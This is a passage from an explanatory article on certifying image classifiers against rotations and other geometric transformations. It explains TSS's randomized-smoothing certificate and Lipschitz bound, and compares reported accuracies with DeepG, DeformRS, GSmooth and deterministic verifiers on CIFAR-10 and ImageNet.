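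The underlying ImageNet network was only 38 per cent accurate. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the network was 78 per cent accurate, a related version certified at least 50 per cent of pictures against the same random attacks. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the network's limited robustness to pixel noise, not the size of the pictures.

### How TSS covers a range of angles

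Li and colleagues' method, TSS, treats transformations differently depending on whether applying one twice is the same as applying it once with another setting:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ)

Here φ(x, α) is the picture x transformed with setting α, and γ depends on α and β but not on the picture. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. Examples are Gaussian blur and changes in brightness or contrast. For resolvable transformations, a system can smooth over the setting itself, as with sideways shifts.

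Li and colleagues call rotation and scaling differentially resolvable. Neither transformation is resolvable, but adding the pixel-by-pixel difference between any two rotated versions of a picture turns one into the other, and that addition is resolvable. If a classifier tolerates small pixel changes, a certificate at one angle therefore also covers nearby angles.

For this reason, TSS doesn't smooth over random angles when it certifies rotation. Its smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. TSS rotates the picture to many evenly spaced angles and calculates how large a pixel change the classifier tolerates at each one. It certifies the picture if the classifier gives the correct label at every sampled angle and

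M < R = (σ/2) · min (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) over the sampled angles

M is the largest L2 distance between any rotated version in the range and the nearest sampled one. If σ is 0.5 and the shares at the worst angle are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.64. Changing a single greyscale pixel from black to white produces a distance of 1, which exceeds this R, so the sampled angles must be very close together to keep M below it.

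Finding M requires checking the angles between the samples. TSS does this with stratified sampling, which uses two levels of angles. The network classifies noisy copies of the picture only at the first-level angles. TSS then places finer angles in each gap, where it only has to rotate the picture and measure distances. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues give an example with 556 first-level angles and 200 finer angles in each gap, which divides the range into about 110,000 small steps.

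A Lipschitz constant L covers the angles within each small step. Let g₁ and g₂ be the squared distances to the same first-level picture at the two ends of a step of width h. If the squared distance can't change faster than L per degree, then within the step it is at most

(g₁ + g₂)/2 + Lh

With invented values of g₁ = 0.20, g₂ = 0.22, L = 50 and h = 0.001°, the limit is 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.26. The distance itself is then at most √0.26 ≈ 0.51, below the 0.64 that the classifier tolerates.

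TSS calculates L separately for each picture. A pixel contributes more if it is far from the centre, where rotation moves it faster, or if it passes over strong differences in brightness. Pixels entering at the corners would cause sudden jumps, so TSS blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture. This removes about 21 per cent of a square picture, but the certificate then does not depend on how the software fills the corners.

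At each first-level angle, TSS classifies up to 10,000 noisy copies. It moves to the next angle as soon as the tolerated change clearly exceeds M, and stops without certifying the picture if any angle fails. Certification still usually took up to 200 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

### Certified and measured accuracy

Li and colleagues tested 500 pictures from each dataset and counted a picture only if the smoothed classifier labelled it correctly and TSS certified it.

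| Dataset and rotation | DeepG | DistSPT | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | 62.5% | 37% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 30° | 10.6% | 22% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, up to 30° | – | 16%, random attacks only | 30.4% |

The comparison with DeepG depends partly on computing time. Li and colleagues stopped DeepG after 1,000 seconds per picture, whereas Cohen and colleagues later let it run for an average of 2,390 seconds on CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 10°. A longer limit might have raised DeepG's result for 30°.

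On ImageNet, the guarantee didn't bring higher measured robustness to rotation. The next table compares TSS with an ordinary network of the same architecture for rotations of up to 30°. The adaptive attack chooses angles based on the model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Random attack | Adaptive attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 40.0% | 37.0% | – |
| TSS | 46.2% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 30.4% |

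The ordinary model classified only 11 more of the 500 pictures correctly than TSS under the random attack, and TSS classified only 4 more correctly under the adaptive one. TSS kept a much larger share of its correct answers under attack, but it had fewer to begin with because noise makes pictures harder to classify.

Changing the noise level didn't solve this problem. With σ = 0.25, clean accuracy rose to 55.6 per cent, but TSS certified 9.8 per cent of pictures because the classifier tolerated only smaller pixel changes. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 32.2 per cent and certified accuracy fell to 20.0 per cent.

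TSS improved measured robustness on CIFAR-10. Under adaptive rotations of up to 30°, accuracy was 69.4 per cent with TSS and 21.4 per cent for the ordinary network. Some of this gain may come from training, which included data augmentation and a consistency penalty. On ImageNet, when the attacker could rotate the picture and change its brightness by up to 20 per cent, accuracy was 36.8 per cent with TSS and 21.2 per cent for the ordinary network.

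### DeformRS and other successors

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, report much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 91.8 per cent for rotations of up to 10°. Their ImageNet figure for the same range is 39 per cent. They draw the random angle uniformly from −λ to λ, which gives a simpler formula:

guaranteed angle = λ · (p_A − p_B)

With λ = 36° and shares of 0.9 and 0.05, the guarantee covers rotations of up to 30.6°.

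These results aren't directly comparable with those of TSS, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge, because DeformRS assumes a different kind of attacker. The attacker changes the angle setting, and the system adds its random angle to that setting and rotates the original picture once, so there is no second interpolation. This fits an attack on a simulator, where software creates the picture from a chosen angle, but not a classifier that receives an already rotated photograph and must rotate it again.

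DeformRS also certified 50.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against combined transformations, with rotations of up to 10°, scaling of up to 20 per cent and shifts of about 5 pixels. TSS's main tests don't combine rotation with translation, so they don't cover the kind of attack that reduced accuracy most in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments.

*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to imitate transformations that are hard to describe with a formula. The network converts the picture and the transformation setting into two lists of numbers, adds the lists and turns the sum into the transformed picture. The system adds random noise to both the setting and the sum, and the certificate corrects for errors in the imitation. GSmooth can therefore certify effects such as zoom blur. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, however, it certified 65.6 per cent of pictures, fewer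 than TSS. Hao and colleagues suggest that TSS did better because Li and colleagues derived its Lipschitz bound specifically for rotation.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) covers only resolvable transformations, which excludes rotation. It reports 49 per cent certified accuracy for its own method and 28 per cent for TSS on ImageNet shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction. But Li and colleagues had already certified 50.0 per cent with TSS for all shifts of up to 100 pixels, which include every shift in the new test. The 28 per cent must therefore come from a different network or different settings, so it is weak evidence that the newer method is better.

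As of December 2026, no smoothing result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have improved on TSS for ImageNet rotations of up to 30°.

### Statistical and deterministic guarantees compared

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network when it classifies a picture once in the ordinary way. *Position* (2025) describes smoothing as turning the model into a new classifier, which then receives the certificate. A system that relies on the certificate must therefore take a vote over randomly altered copies of every picture. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certification usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input. Using fewer copies saves time, but the system may have to abstain when the vote is close.

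DeepG and its successor Super-DeepG certify the ordinary network. The checking can be slow, but the network runs at its normal speed afterwards. Their certificates have no built-in chance of error, whereas an error rate of 0.1 per cent per certificate would allow about 1,000 false ones in a million. Cohen and colleagues rule out randomized smoothing for their aircraft work, as they did H²V, because it isn't deterministic.

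The guarantee in TSS is only partly statistical. TSS estimates the vote shares by sampling, but it mathematically bounds the distance between rotated pictures for every angle in the range. DistSPT instead estimates its limit on the interpolation error statistically.

The two approaches now certify similar shares of small pictures. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, TSS certified 70.6 per cent of 500 pictures and Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. Smoothing still has a clear advantage in scaling to full-size ImageNet pictures, since Super-DeepG's hardest published test was on Tiny ImageNet.
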